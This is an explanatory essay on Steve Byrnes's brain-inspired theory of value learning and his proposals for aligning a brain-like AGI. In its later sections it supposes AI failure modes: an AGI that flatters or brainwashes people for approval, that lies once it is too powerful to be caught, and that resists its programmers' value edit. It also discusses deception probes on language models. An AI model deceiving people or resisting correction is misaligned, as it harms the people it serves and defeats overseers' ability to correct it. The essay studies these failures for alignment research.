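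His solution is that part of the context stays the same throughout. The sights and sounds change on the way upstairs, but the idea "I'm going to put on my sweater" remains active from the first step until the sweater is on. Signals that represent this idea are among the predictor's inputs. When the override arrives, it increases their weights, which raises the estimate whenever the idea is active.

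The chain shows this effect if the predictor has a single input, "the plan is in mind", with a value of 1 in A, B and C. The weight starts at 0. In the first episode, A and B produce no error, and the reward after C raises the weight to 0.5. Because the three situations share the input, all their values are now 0.5. In the second episode, A and B again produce no error, since the value of each already matches the value of the next, and the reward raises the weight to 0.75. One-step TD learning gives the same result as Monte Carlo labels without storing a record of the episode.

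This works only if the agent already has a suitable concept and keeps it active until the result arrives. Predictive learning can supply the concept as part of the world-model. But a diner who falls ill the morning after eating bad oysters probably wasn't thinking about illness at dinner. To connect the illness to the oysters, the diner has to remember the oysters while feeling ill, which makes the thought of oysters part of the context again.

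A shared input can also spread credit too widely. If the plan is the only input, the predictor gives the same estimate whether the sweater is in the drawer or in the wash. To distinguish the two cases, it needs other inputs, as well as labels from trips that ended in an empty drawer.

Interruptions cause a further problem for long plans. Byrnes imagines doing math homework and wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation, when 0.2 seconds later a phone alarm reminds him of an appointment. Ordinary TD learning would label the square-root idea with the value of thinking about the appointment, although the alarm is no evidence about the algebra. Byrnes proposes that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero at such moments. People could then leave a half-finished plan and return to it without the interruption changing how good the plan seems.

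### The next reward or the sum of rewards

A long-term predictor estimates the next override, whereas a textbook value function estimates the sum of all future rewards, usually discounted. Byrnes calls the first arrangement "switch" and the second "summation", after the component that combines the predictor's output with the signal from the innate circuit.

If an agent is about to receive a reward of 3 and later a reward of 5, the first label is 3 under switch and 8 under summation (without a discount). After the first reward arrives, the label is 5 under both. The estimate therefore rises under switch, because the next reward is larger, and falls under summation, because less reward remains.

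Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to switch, and his main argument uses the example of stubbing a toe. Sometimes the toe hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40, but he doesn't think of the second case as twice as bad, and five minutes later he couldn't say how long the pain had lasted. If each second of pain counts as −1, summation gives −20 and −40, while switch gives −1 both times. He relates this to the peak-end rule, the psychological finding that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

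The argument is suggestive but weak. How people remember pain may differ from how a predictor in the brain values a plan that would cause it. Byrnes also concedes that summation can produce the same result as switch if the reward depends on the predictor's estimate. The summation label is *r* + V′, where V′ is the predictor's next estimate. If the innate circuit sends *r* = R − V′, the label is R, as it would be under switch. A circuit with access to the predictor's output could imitate either arrangement, so a psychological observation cannot easily show which one the brain uses.

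Byrnes argues that switch can account for distant outcomes, though it seems to have an obvious weakness in long-term planning. He imagines a delicious jelly bean, but a monster will bite off the eater's arm tomorrow. If the jelly bean is worth +1 and the bite −100, summation values the plan at −99. Under switch, the label for eating the jelly bean is +1, because the next reward is the taste. But people would think of the monster before eating, he says, and a plan that includes the monster already seems bad.

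This leaves much of the prediction to the world-model instead of the value predictor. The agent has to know about the monster and think of it at the right moment. A summation predictor could learn from repeated experience to avoid the jelly bean without thinking about monsters. Copying the switch design into a machine with a poor world-model would produce an agent that takes small pleasures and ignores large harms the next day.

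The two arrangements agree whenever an episode contains only one reward and there is no discount, as in Go. But if a programmer sent the textbook's reward of 0 as an override after every ordinary move, a switch predictor would treat each 0 as the game's outcome and end up giving nearly every position a value of 0.

Byrnes has no strong view on which is better in principle, and he doesn't think the choice matters much to his larger theory.

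### Objections to training on the predictor's own output

Readers of Byrnes's post have asked whether the feedback loop would work. One pointed out that a predictor that receives its own output as a label 300 milliseconds later has no error if its output is constant, but also has none if its output repeats any pattern every 300 milliseconds. A wave that rises and falls once in that time would fit. The reader speculated that epileptic seizures might be a failure of this kind.

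Byrnes agreed that such a wave would produce no error while the circuit defers to the predictor. But his predictor computes its output from the context and its parameters, so the output can change only if one of them does, and he expects the parameters to change slowly. He also noted that epilepsy has many causes and can start in brain areas that he doesn't think do this kind of prediction.

Real neurons can fire rhythmically even when their input is constant, as the reader replied, but overrides would tend to remove a learned rhythm. An override that lasts a second covers more than three full cycles of the wave, so it gives the peaks and troughs the same label and flattens both. To preserve the wave, the reader had to invent brief overrides that alternate between 1 and 0 in time with it, and in that case the wave matches every label the predictor receives. A rhythm could still arise if the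 output affects the context, a second loop that Byrnes's toy model leaves out. For example, a racing heart can add to the sensations that predict danger.

The same reader objected to Byrnes's suggestion that the circuit might smooth the labels over time to prevent fast oscillation. The reader argued that overrides can be rare and brief, so smoothing could remove the only signal the predictor learns from. A filter that averages over roughly ten seconds would indeed reduce a 0.3-second override to about 3 percent of its size. Byrnes later agreed that such a filter was unlikely for reactions like flinching.

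They also disagreed about how fast the parameters could change. The reader argued that if overrides occupy one second in a week, a slow learner would need a very long time to improve. Byrnes replied that many overrides last longer, since Burns probably stayed on the ladder for at least five or ten seconds after he became calm, and that memory could replay the event later and provide more training. He added that a predictor can learn slowly but, once trained, react to a new context immediately, even if its parameters have stopped changing. The reader accepted this distinction but doubted that people flinch often enough in a lifetime for slow learning to work. Byrnes was unsure whether the amygdala, a region involved in fear, can learn from a single event.

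Another reader questioned whether the enzyme predictor is really predicting the next override. Suppose it correctly keeps production low for hours between meals, even though the next override will probably come at dinner and turn production up. If its output were high instead, the circuit would soon turn it down, so the predictor's output helps determine which override comes next.

Byrnes answered that he was describing the state in which training stops changing the average output. In his example, overrides are always 0 or 10 and the context never changes. At an output of 2, production is nearly always too high, so 90 percent of overrides are 0 and the average override is 1. Training then lowers the output, which makes overrides of 10 more common. At an output of 1.7, 17 percent of overrides are 10, so the average override is also 1.7 and the output stops drifting. He conceded that "prediction"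 may be a misleading word, since it usually means forecasting something that the forecast doesn't affect.

He also described a case with no single correct answer. If every override copied the predictor's current output, the predictor would keep whatever value it started with. The same thing happens if two situations follow each other forever without an override. The error is zero whether both values are 0.2 or both are 0.7. Without overrides, the loop can make the estimates consistent but not correct.

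When overrides are rare, a wrong value can keep growing, which is worse than staying stuck. Suppose a predictor has one weight, and its input is 1 in a first situation and 2 in a second, which always follows. The true value of both is 0, but the weight is 1. The predictor therefore outputs 1 in the first situation and 2 in the second, so the bootstrapped label for the first is 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises the weight to 1.1. The second output is now 2.2, so the next update on the first situation raises the weight to 1.21, and each later one raises it by another tenth. If each of these updates is followed by one that trains the second situation on its true label of 0, the weight instead shrinks by about a third per round.

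The readers were right that an error of zero inside the loop doesn't show that the estimate is correct. Their objections don't rule out the design, because frequent overrides in the right situations can correct both the stuck value and the growing one. Whether the brain provides these overrides often enough is an open question. Byrnes says he has only worked through the algorithm in his head and has not simulated it, and Sutton's proofs that TD learning converges apply to special cases. In Byrnes's model, a person who avoids every ladder could keep a needless fear of heights for life, because the override that would correct it comes only after 15 minutes at the top.

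## Where the brain's labels come from

Predicting fear on a ladder and predicting the need for enzymes before a meal require different labels, since the arrival of food provides no information about heights. Byrnes therefore pairs each Thought Assessor, which scores the current thought on a single quality, with its own innate circuit in the Steering Subsystem. One assessor estimates whether the mouth should be producing saliva, and others do the same for goosebumps, tears, freezing in fear and the stress hormone cortisol. Another estimates valence, Byrnes's term for how good or bad the thought is overall. This assessor is the closest part of his model to the value function in reinforcement learning.

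The genome fixes the list of qualities, and experience determines which thoughts score highly on each. Byrnes says that everybody has a goosebumps predictor but nobody has a debt predictor. A person can still learn to dread debt if thoughts of unpaid bills start to raise the cortisol score and lower the valence.

### How a cracker trains the salivation predictor

Suppose a child bites into a cracker for the first time. Taste signals travel from the tongue to the brainstem, where an innate circuit detects food. The mouth is dry, so the circuit overrides the inactive salivation predictor with a label meaning that saliva should already have been flowing. Training strengthens the predictor's response to inputs that were active just before the bite, such as the rustle of the packet and the thought "I'm going to eat this".

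After a few more crackers, the child's mouth waters at the rustle of the packet. If the packet is often empty, the circuit sends the opposite labels and the response weakens. Years later, reading a description on a menu can also make the person's mouth water, even though no brainstem circuit can interpret text.

Byrnes compares the Thought Assessors to teaching assistants at a university and the innate circuits to professors. A teaching assistant in mathematics starts by grading at random, and the professor steps in when a grade is badly wrong. The assistant gradually learns to grade well by looking at the students' tests. In the English department, a different assistant learns from a different professor. The innate circuits can be simple because they only need to determine the right answer in hindsight. A circuit that detects an electric shock can send a signal that the fear predictor should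 have been active a moment ago, without identifying the warning signs of the shock.

The analogy is misleading in one respect. A professor could read an essay and explain what was wrong with it, but the salivation circuit has no access to the thoughts that its predictor scores.

Byrnes also finds the picture plausible from introspection. People can't salivate or cry on command the way they can wiggle a thumb, but they can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. He would expect this if tears depend on a predictor that takes thoughts as input and is trained by the brainstem. Other theories of involuntary reactions could also explain it.

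### What an innate circuit can recognise

An innate circuit can label only what it can detect without using the learned world-model. The genome can build detectors for pain, sweetness, body temperature and simple patterns of sight and sound, but it cannot wire a circuit to a learned concept such as a restaurant or a promise. In *Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* (2024), Byrnes gives the example of a brainstem circuit for skittering spiders. Because the circuit responds to a certain kind of shape and movement, it also fires at centipedes and misses a venomous spider that sits still. But a predictor trained on its labels can learn to produce the same jittery feeling at a cobweb, the word "spider" or a particular corner of the basement.

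Training can thus extend a reaction far beyond what the detector responds to, but it needs a detector to start from. A reader of Byrnes's posts asked how anyone would set up such a circuit for deception. Taste eventually confirms or refutes a prediction of food, but a successful lie may never produce a sensation that distinguishes it from the truth. Someone replied that it might be better to look for simpler signals that lead to good behaviour indirectly, even if they don't match any concept people have a word for.

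The circuits have one other source of information, the predictors' scores. Byrnes illustrates this with an experiment from Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Rats learned that when a certain lever appeared, a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea would follow, and they shrank away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it.

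A single value predictor would have kept its old low estimate until new labels arrived. On Byrnes's account, a separate predictor signalled that salt was coming, and an innate circuit combined that signal with the body's lack of salt and overruled the low valence. The result shows that the rats' response to the lever depended on more than a stored value, but not necessarily on a dedicated salt predictor, since a rat with a good world-model could also have worked out what the lever now meant.

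### Dopamine and prediction error

If the brain trains value predictors in this way, researchers should be able to find the signals that train them. The best-known evidence is in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, which draws on recordings from individual monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The monkeys received drops of fruit juice, and after some training a light or sound came shortly before each drop.

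At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that the cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its normal level when the juice was due.

The pattern matches the error in TD learning. The cue raises the estimate unexpectedly, so the error is positive. The error is zero when the juice arrives as expected and negative when it doesn't arrive. Many later experiments have found similar responses. They support the idea that the brain has something like a value predictor, but they don't distinguish Byrnes's version from others, because a single value function with no bank of bodily predictors would produce the same result.

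Byrnes's theory needs further training signals for cortisol, freezing and the rest, and he thinks other dopamine neurons carry them. *Aversion Hot Spots in the Dopamine System*, a 2020 review by Verharen and colleagues, describes some dopamine neurons that become more active when something unpleasant happens. This would be odd if their signal meant "better than expected", but Byrnes points out that it makes sense if the signal means "you should have been freezing", since a mouse that gets a fright had too low a freezing score beforehand. He judges that four of the five regions that receive these signals contain bodily predictors, and he explains the fifth differently.

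Byrnes has also withdrawn some of his evidence. *Specialized Coding of Sensory, Motor and Cognitive Variables in VTA Dopamine Neurons* (Engelhard et al., 2019) reports recordings from mice running through a virtual maze, in which some dopamine neurons tracked variables such as position and speed. Byrnes once took this variety as support for his bank of predictors, but he removed the passage after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that the variety had a different explanation.

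Anatomy offers some evidence too. Lischinsky and colleagues (2023) studied two small groups of cells in the mouse amygdala that come from different embryonic origins. The groups became active in very different circumstances and connected to different cells downstream, as we would expect of dedicated predictors. But the researchers didn't identify a separate label for each group, and Byrnes says he has no very solid evidence either way. It is well established that dopamine neurons differ, but the claim that each bodily predictor gets its own label is still a conjecture.

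### Separate labels in the fruit fly

The closest match to Byrnes's diagram is the fruit fly's mushroom body, a brain structure used for learning about smells. It has about 2,000 neurons that represent odours. *The Neuronal Architecture of the Mushroom Body Provides a Logic for Associative Learning* (Aso et al., 2014) maps their fibres through 15 compartments, each with its own output neurons and its own dopamine neurons. The same description of the odour therefore reaches many small learning modules, each of which can learn something different from it.

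Researchers can supply the label themselves. In *Writing Memories with Light-Addressable Reinforcement Circuitry* (2009), Claridge-Chang and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine neurons while flies smelled an odour. The flies later avoided that odour as if it had been paired with an electric shock, although nothing bad had happened to them.

This is good evidence that a brain can train separate predictors on separate innate signals. Unlike in the simple update rule, dopamine in the mushroom body often weakens active connections instead of strengthening them. Byrnes allows for this by leaving open whether dopamine carries the label, the error or the negative of either. He cites some genetic evidence that the fly's circuits share an origin with part of the mammalian forebrain. Even if they do, mammals may not have kept the arrangement.

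### Learning backwards from the reward

Jeong and colleagues (2022) dispute the view that dopamine signals a prediction error. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations*, they argue that animals learn by looking back from a reward to see what tends to come before it.

Suppose a bell rings 100 times, food follows 10 of those rings, and food never comes without the bell. The probability that food follows a bell is 10 percent, and the probability that a bell preceded a meal is 100 percent. An animal that knows how often bells and meals occur can calculate the first probability from the second, since 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. On this account, dopamine marks an event as important enough to trace to its cause.

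The two theories differ on how dopamine should respond to sugar that arrives at random with no cue. If dopamine is a prediction error, the response to each drop should stay level or shrink as mice come to expect sugar in that place. Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and found that the response grew with experience, as their theory predicted.

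Qian and colleagues (2025) tested the theories against each other in *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals during Associative Learning*. Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward, and then the researchers added rewards between trials. When these extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second odour came before the extra rewards, neither response changed. The backward-looking model did not explain this difference, but a TD model did once the researchers gave it a suitable representation of the time between trials.

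A later paper from the laboratory behind the 2022 paper, *Duration between Rewards Controls the Rate of Behavioral and Dopaminergic Learning* (Burke et al., 2026), raises a different difficulty for TD learning. Two groups of mice had the same total training time, but one group had a tenth as many pairings of cue and reward. That group learned about ten times as much from each pairing. Under the simple update rule with a fixed learning rate, a label has the same effect however long the animal has waited for it. TD learning could explain the finding if the learning rate depended on the time between rewards, but the standard theory gives no reason to expect that.

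The dispute is mainly about the learning rule. Under either theory, something innate has to recognise sugar as important before the animal can learn what predicts it, so the dispute affects Byrnes's proposal less than it might seem. But if Jeong and colleagues are right, the dopamine signal is neither a label nor an error, and Byrnes would need another explanation of how the innate circuits correct their predictors.

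### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

The limit on what innate circuits can label depends on another disputed claim, that the cortex starts without useful content. This is a central hypothesis of *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain* (2026 revision). Byrnes thinks it is true, so he assumes that the genome cannot connect a circuit directly to a concept such as "cheating". The genome could do so if evolution had built the concept into a fixed place in the cortex.

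In *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he says that many computational neuroscientists who model the brain as a network of simple units would agree with him, as would Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both build theories of the cortex. He expects disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind has innate specialised parts. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thinking as a kind of probabilistic program would probably also disagree.

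O'Reilly (2026), one of his allies, makes a detailed case in *This Is How the Neocortex Learns* that the cortex learns by making a prediction and then registering the outcome about a tenth of a second later, using the same neurons for both. The change in a neuron's activity between the two moments serves as the error, so the brain needs no separate neurons to calculate it.

The main new evidence comes from Jang and colleagues (2026), who stimulated connected pairs of neurons in a laboratory preparation. Each trial had two 100-millisecond halves, each with a rate of 25 or 50 pulses per second. After ten repetitions, connections had strengthened if the rate rose from 25 to 50 and weakened if it fell from 50 to 25. They showed no net change if the rate stayed the same, even at 50. A traditional theory in which strong joint activity strengthens a connection would have predicted the most strengthening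 when the rate stayed at 50.

This supports a learning rule but doesn't show what the cortex contains before it starts learning. A cortex with innate concepts could use the same rule to refine them. O'Reilly also presents his paper as a provocative case for one theory. He and Byrnes both work at the Astera Institute, a research organisation.

A reader of Byrnes's posts asked why evolution would not give some parts of the cortex a head start if it could. Byrnes replied that the cortex may scramble its inputs in a locally random way, so the genome could not specify which connections to preset. The reader also argued that learning without strong built-in assumptions is computationally hopeless. Byrnes offered image-recognition networks as a counterexample because they start with random weights. But their architecture is suited to images, so the example does not rule out innate structure of that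 kind. The evidence does not yet settle whether evolution gives parts of the cortex a head start.

### How a circuit could label admiration

Social feelings are the hardest case for the theory. A person can feel good for days after learning that someone she respects admires her. The admiration produces no taste or pain, and no innate circuit can read the thought "she admires me" in the world-model. Byrnes thinks people couldn't reason their way to such feelings without innate labels, because reasoning alone can't make anything matter. If programmers set every reward to zero in MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, it would produce random moves forever and never start to care about justice. He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and other social behaviour.

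Byrnes worked on this problem for years. His first attempt, *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts*, gave examples only to suggest what kind of algorithm to look for. His later proposal starts with simple detectors for faces, voices and the way people walk. When one fires, it turns on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". Predictors trained on this signal can later turn it on even when nobody is in the room.

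The next step uses a predictor of the person's own pleasure. It trains only while she is attending to feelings from her own body, and it learns that the concept of pleasure in her world-model goes with actual pleasure, which seems trivial. But Byrnes proposes that when she notices her boss Zoe, her brain stops attending to her own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling active in the world-model at that moment is one she associates with Zoe. The predictor doesn't distinguish between these feelings and her own, so if Zoe seems pleased, its score for pleasure goes up. The innate circuit combines this score with the signal that she is thinking of another person, and together they indicate that someone else is feeling good.

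The circuit then turns this into a reward. In simplified form:

reward = friend or enemy × how pleased the other person seems × how much the encounter matters

The first factor is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and the last depends on how aroused the person is. If a friend (+1) seems unhappy (−0.5) in an encounter that matters a lot (2), the reward is −1. For an enemy (−1), the reward would be +1, which is how Byrnes explains spite.

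The circuit rewards a person for being admired because of when the detectors fire, even though the formula has no term for admiration. The detectors fire most strongly when someone makes eye contact with her, turns to face her or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about her. The circuit therefore rewards her mostly when others feel good while thinking about her. After enough of these rewards, the valence predictor gives high scores to thoughts of being liked.

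This gets around the constraint, but it gives a label for something slightly different from admiration. The circuit responds to how pleased Zoe seems, so the reward arrives even if she is only being polite. The pleasure predictor trains only on its owner's feelings, so it never receives a label for what Zoe really felt. A mistake about Zoe can be corrected only if the world-model learns more about her.

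Byrnes says he feels sure of the detectors and the predictors and fairly confident about the brief shift of attention, but he calls the social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where in the hypothalamus the signal for thinking of another person would be. To find it, he suggests locating the brain's innate face detector and checking each area it connects to.

The animal evidence for Byrnes's circuit is weak. Rats will free a trapped companion if they feel friendly towards it, and in a maze they will choose the arm that helps another rat. Byrnes concedes that neither result requires his circuit, since rats might just find happy squeaks rewarding. The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* combines findings on vision, learning and attention, but still calls the result a sketch.

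### Social drives in a machine

Programmers who built an AGI on the brain's principles could choose its innate circuits, and human social drives are one possible source of labels. In *Notes on Technical Alignment via Human-Like Social Drives* (2026), Byrnes considers this approach and would copy two drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward (a friend seems pleased) and Approval Reward (a friend seems pleased while thinking about me). He would leave out spite by fixing the first factor in the formula at a positive value.

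Neither drive is safe alone. A powerful AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward could restrain it, because in people this drive also leads to pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes. But an AGI that wanted approval could also get it by flattering or brainwashing people. Byrnes debates at length whether pride in honesty would survive once an AGI was too powerful to be caught lying. He concludes that it could, but only in certain set-ups.

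He hopes to get there through an AGI that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things. He thinks that in people like himself, this temperament grows into pride in finding the truth and telling others. He doesn't fully understand how that happens. He says he expects his favourite plan to fail, but he likes the alternatives less.

Nobody could write the code yet. The learning algorithm for such an AGI doesn't exist, and neither does a detailed model of human emotions for the circuits to use. The programmers would need detectors that respond to all people but not to teddy bears, or the AGI might ignore some humans and spend resources on toys. They would also have to decide how strong each drive should be, and Byrnes can say only that a workable setting should exist between too weak to matter and strong enough to overwhelm everything else.

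Even leaving out spite could cause trouble. In the proposed human circuit, people recognise a feeling in others through a predictor trained on that feeling in themselves, so an AGI that had never felt spite might fail to notice it in people. Byrnes suggests that it might need a small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

The biggest gap is how to connect the innate circuits to the AGI's concepts of human feelings. The AGI could have emotions of its own and learn to recognise them in others, as people do in Byrnes's theory. Programmers could also try to build the concepts in by hand, but he doubts this would work, because most of the difficulty is in how feelings relate to everything else in the world. He leans towards a third method, in which the AGI watches a lot of video and forms its own concepts of what people feel, and the programmers then find and label those concepts.

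## Labelling video for an artificial agent

An AGI could learn from video, with people labelling what it has learned. Programmers could use this same method to give the AGI motives other than human social drives. Predictors of goosebumps and cortisol would be of little use to a machine, and its designers can choose others.

Byrnes's proposal has five steps. First, the programmers choose the qualities they want the AGI to judge. The AGI then watches a great deal of video and builds a world-model from it. People label the video second by second, marking when each quality is present. These labels train a set of value predictors, one per quality, which take the AGI's internal activity as input. Finally, the labelling stops, the programmers freeze the predictors, and the AGI starts work, with the predictors scoring its plans. Byrnes offers this as brainstorming and says he holds these opinions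 less firmly than any others in his series on brain-like AGI.

### Choosing the qualities

His first group of Thought Assessors is about safety. He gives six examples of what such a predictor could check in a plan:

- The AGI is being helpful.
- The AGI does not tamper with its own code, learning process or motivation.
- The AGI does not deceive or manipulate anyone.
- Nobody gets hurt.
- The plan follows human norms, or is something an ethical person might plausibly do.
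- The plan has a low impact, by common-sense standards.

The items overlap, and Byrnes allows that the first might cover all the others, a view he connects with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He would still keep them separate so that programmers could change the weight of each one while the AGI is running, and because one predictor might catch a plan that another missed. He gives tampering and deception their own predictors because he thinks they are especially likely and especially dangerous.

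The item about ethical people is meant to catch plans that nobody thought to forbid. When programmers rule out one bad strategy, a capable planner tends to find the nearest one they missed. A predictor of what an ethical person might do works more like a list of permitted things, so a strange plan should score low even if nobody foresaw it. Byrnes expects readers to look for loopholes, such as an ethical person under alien mind control who turns the world into paperclips. He answers that the predictor compares a plan with labelled examples and never interprets the wording of the rule. Its scores therefore depend entirely on those examples, and are unreliable for a plan unlike any of them.

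The second group of predictors is about the task, such as whether a plan will reduce global warming or lead to a better solar panel. Byrnes thinks an AGI with only these predictors would be catastrophic. They might be acceptable if a plan also had to score well on helpfulness. Or they might be unnecessary, since a helpful AGI would work on reducing global warming anyway if its supervisor wanted that.

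The third group of predictors indicates what a thought is about, without influencing the AGI's choices. The programmers use these predictors for testing and monitoring. Byrnes suggests 30,000 of them, one for every word in the dictionary. He thinks even ten million might increase the AGI's computation by only 1 percent, but says he doesn't know. Labels would be a more obvious bottleneck. Marking 30,000 qualities every second takes 108 million marks per hour of video, so most of these labels would have to come from software. Byrnes expects machine-learning specialists to improve on the scheme with language models, or with the concepts in Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense knowledge.

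### From a labelled clip to a judgement about a plan

Suppose in one video Alice sells Bob a car and tells him it has never been in an accident, although an earlier scene showed the crash. If the AGI follows the story, its activity during the lie represents deception as well as Alice, Bob and the car. A person labels those seconds 1 for deception. At first the predictor also gives weight to the activity representing the car, as it did to the bark in the golf example. After enough clips that show cars but no lies, or lies but no cars, most of the weight should be on the activity that lies have in common.

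Later, the AGI considers telling a customer that a program has no known faults. If the same internal activity represents deception here, the predictor gives the plan a high deception score, even though no labelled clip mentioned software. In Byrnes's account of the brain, a menu makes a person's mouth water in the same way.

Hindsight is also easy to apply when labelling a recording. The labeller can watch the whole film, learn in the ninetieth minute that Alice lied in the tenth, and go back to mark the lie. If the film is fiction, the script determines who was lying, whereas nobody can look that up for real conduct.

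One reader of Byrnes's post objected that no simple circuit could detect human flourishing and produce the labels. Byrnes replied that human viewers could instead mark the seconds of video that show good examples of human flourishing or in which somebody says those words. The predictor should then link most strongly to the AGI's concept of flourishing and more weakly to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom. The labellers watch only the video and need no access to the AGI's internal activity. Byrnes called this "a lousy way" that had some chance of working after a good deal more thought. The reader then objected that as the AGI became more capable, nobody could tell whether the predictor was generalising wrongly, and Byrnes agreed.

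### Combining the scores

A bank of predictors gives each plan a list of scores, but the AGI needs a single number to choose between plans. Byrnes thinks the obvious method, adding up the scores, is probably a bad one, because an extremely high score on one quality could make up for a catastrophic score on another.

| | Honesty | Harmlessness | Task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 6.0 |
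| Plan B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |

Plan A is almost certainly dishonest, and it wins by a wide margin because the task score has no upper limit.

Byrnes would first pass each score through a function with strongly diminishing returns, or set minimum scores, or both. The result depends on how strongly the returns diminish. With square roots, plan A still wins, by 3.50 to 2.90. With logarithms it loses, by −0.80 to −0.21, because the logarithm of a score near zero is a large negative number. But even with logarithms, a high enough task score can outweigh dishonesty, and plan A would win again if its task score rose above 9.

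A minimum score of 0.5 on both honesty and harmlessness would rule out plan A, however well it does the task. Errors in the predictor could still let a dishonest plan through. Suppose a dishonest plan deserves an honesty score of 0.3, and the predictor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan then has about a 2 percent chance of scoring at least 0.5. An AGI that considers 100 such plans, with independent errors, has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. Raising the minimum to 0.7 makes this very unlikely, but it also rejects about one in six plans that deserve a 0.8.

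Byrnes claims no expertise in these details and points to existing research on "scalarization", the combining of several values into one.

### Giving a single concept a high value

Byrnes also describes a simpler variant, which he calls a plan for mediocre alignment. It is roughly what he would suggest if somebody published a dangerous brain-like algorithm tomorrow. He introduces it with a story in which the person you admire most tells you, at an impressionable moment, that the moon is wonderful. From then on you look at the moon more often. You might collect moon-themed trading cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, and you would strongly oppose a villain who wanted to blow up the moon.

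In Byrnes's model, a single change in the value function produces all of this. A thought's valence is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. Suppose the thought of a moon poster is half "moon", with a valence of 0, and half "poster on the wall", with a valence of 1, so the whole thought has a valence of 0.5. If the valence of "moon" rises to 10, the thought's valence rises to 5.5, even if the person has never thought about moon posters. The villain's plan gets a negative valence because the moon is present in the first half of the thought and absent in the second, so the value drops. Byrnes compares this to the change over time in TD learning but is unsure of the details.

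For the AGI, the programmers would find the internal activity that represents "human flourishing" and directly set its value very high. They could set the value of everything else to zero. The labels have a narrower use here than in the first proposal, since they are needed only to identify the activity. Byrnes picked flourishing as an example partly because it has recognisable real-world instances, whereas some philosophical ideals for AGI are so abstract that he couldn't tell whether a given scenario matched them.

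Byrnes answers several objections to the plan, often with "I don't know". One objection is that the AGI might neglect to recharge its batteries if recharging has no value. An AGI with perfect foresight would recharge anyway, because it would see that flourishing depends on it. A realistic one would probably need to place some value on useful habits, so Byrnes would let the old values fade gradually while steps towards flourishing gained value. The AGI could come to care about those steps for their own sake. He hopes they would always carry less value than flourishing itself, since they get their value from it.

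The programmers must also time the edit carefully. They can't find the concept of flourishing until the AGI understands it, and they need to make the edit before the AGI is both able and willing to resist. Byrnes hopes there is a gap between these two points. Keeping the AGI isolated might widen the gap, as might a first stage of training in which it only watches and predicts.

Another worry is that the AGI would deceive itself into believing that people are flourishing. Byrnes replied that someone who loves the moon wouldn't arrange to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon, because that plan would score badly under their current values. A reader answered that people make this kind of mistake all the time. Someone whose only idea of the moon is a white circle will protect a white circle, and will evaluate any correction with the same value function that counts a paper circle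 as the moon. Byrnes distinguished an AGI that has the right concept but makes mistakes about it from one whose programmers attached the value to the wrong concept. His reply about the paper moon covers only the first kind.

He says he can't tell whether the plan would lead to a good outcome, by which he means a future much better than the present but far short of the best possible one.

### What the label attaches to

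If the labellers mark every moment when someone in a video says "human flourishing", the agent's internal activity that correlates with those marks might represent flourishing, a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. Byrnes raises this problem himself and accepts that it could make the plan fail.

The update rule from the golf example shows what could go wrong. The predictor here has three inputs, one for flourishing, one for the spoken words, and one for flourishing as something seen on a screen. In the first batch of clips, all three are active whenever the label is 1, and none is active when it is 0. The weights start at zero, and each settles at one third. The labellers then add clips in which people flourish and nobody mentions it, labelled 1, and clips in which someone says the words amid misery, labelled 0. These clips reduce the weight of the words to zero and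 raise the other two weights to one half each.

| Situation | Score after first batch | Score after extra clips |
|---|---|---|
| Film of people flourishing, words spoken | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film of people flourishing, words not spoken | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Film of misery, words spoken | 0.33 | 0 |
| Real people flourishing, words not spoken | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The extra clips fix the confusion about words, but a film of happy people still scores twice as high as real happy people. More video cannot correct this, because every example of flourishing in a video is also flourishing on a screen. Byrnes notes that an AGI may need some training in the real world with a robot body before it treats the world as real and videos as something else. That would be slower and more expensive than watching videos, and a competitor might skip it.

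His main reply is that the programmers should check a candidate concept before giving it any value. They would use interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents, to see when the candidate is active and what it connects to. In the example, they could show the AGI a real scene and notice that the activity was only half as strong.

### Whether probes find the intended concept

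Researchers already train small predictors on the internal activity of language models. They call them probes, and a probe for deception is built much like a Thought Assessor for deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the standard formula:

P(deceptive) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one point, *w* is an equally long list of learned weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An even simpler probe sets *w* to the average activity on deceptive examples minus the average on honest ones.

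Some evidence suggests that a large network contains the kind of concepts Byrnes wants to find. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of broad emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is harder to get labels to pick out the intended concept without also picking out related ones, and experiments on deception have had mixed results.

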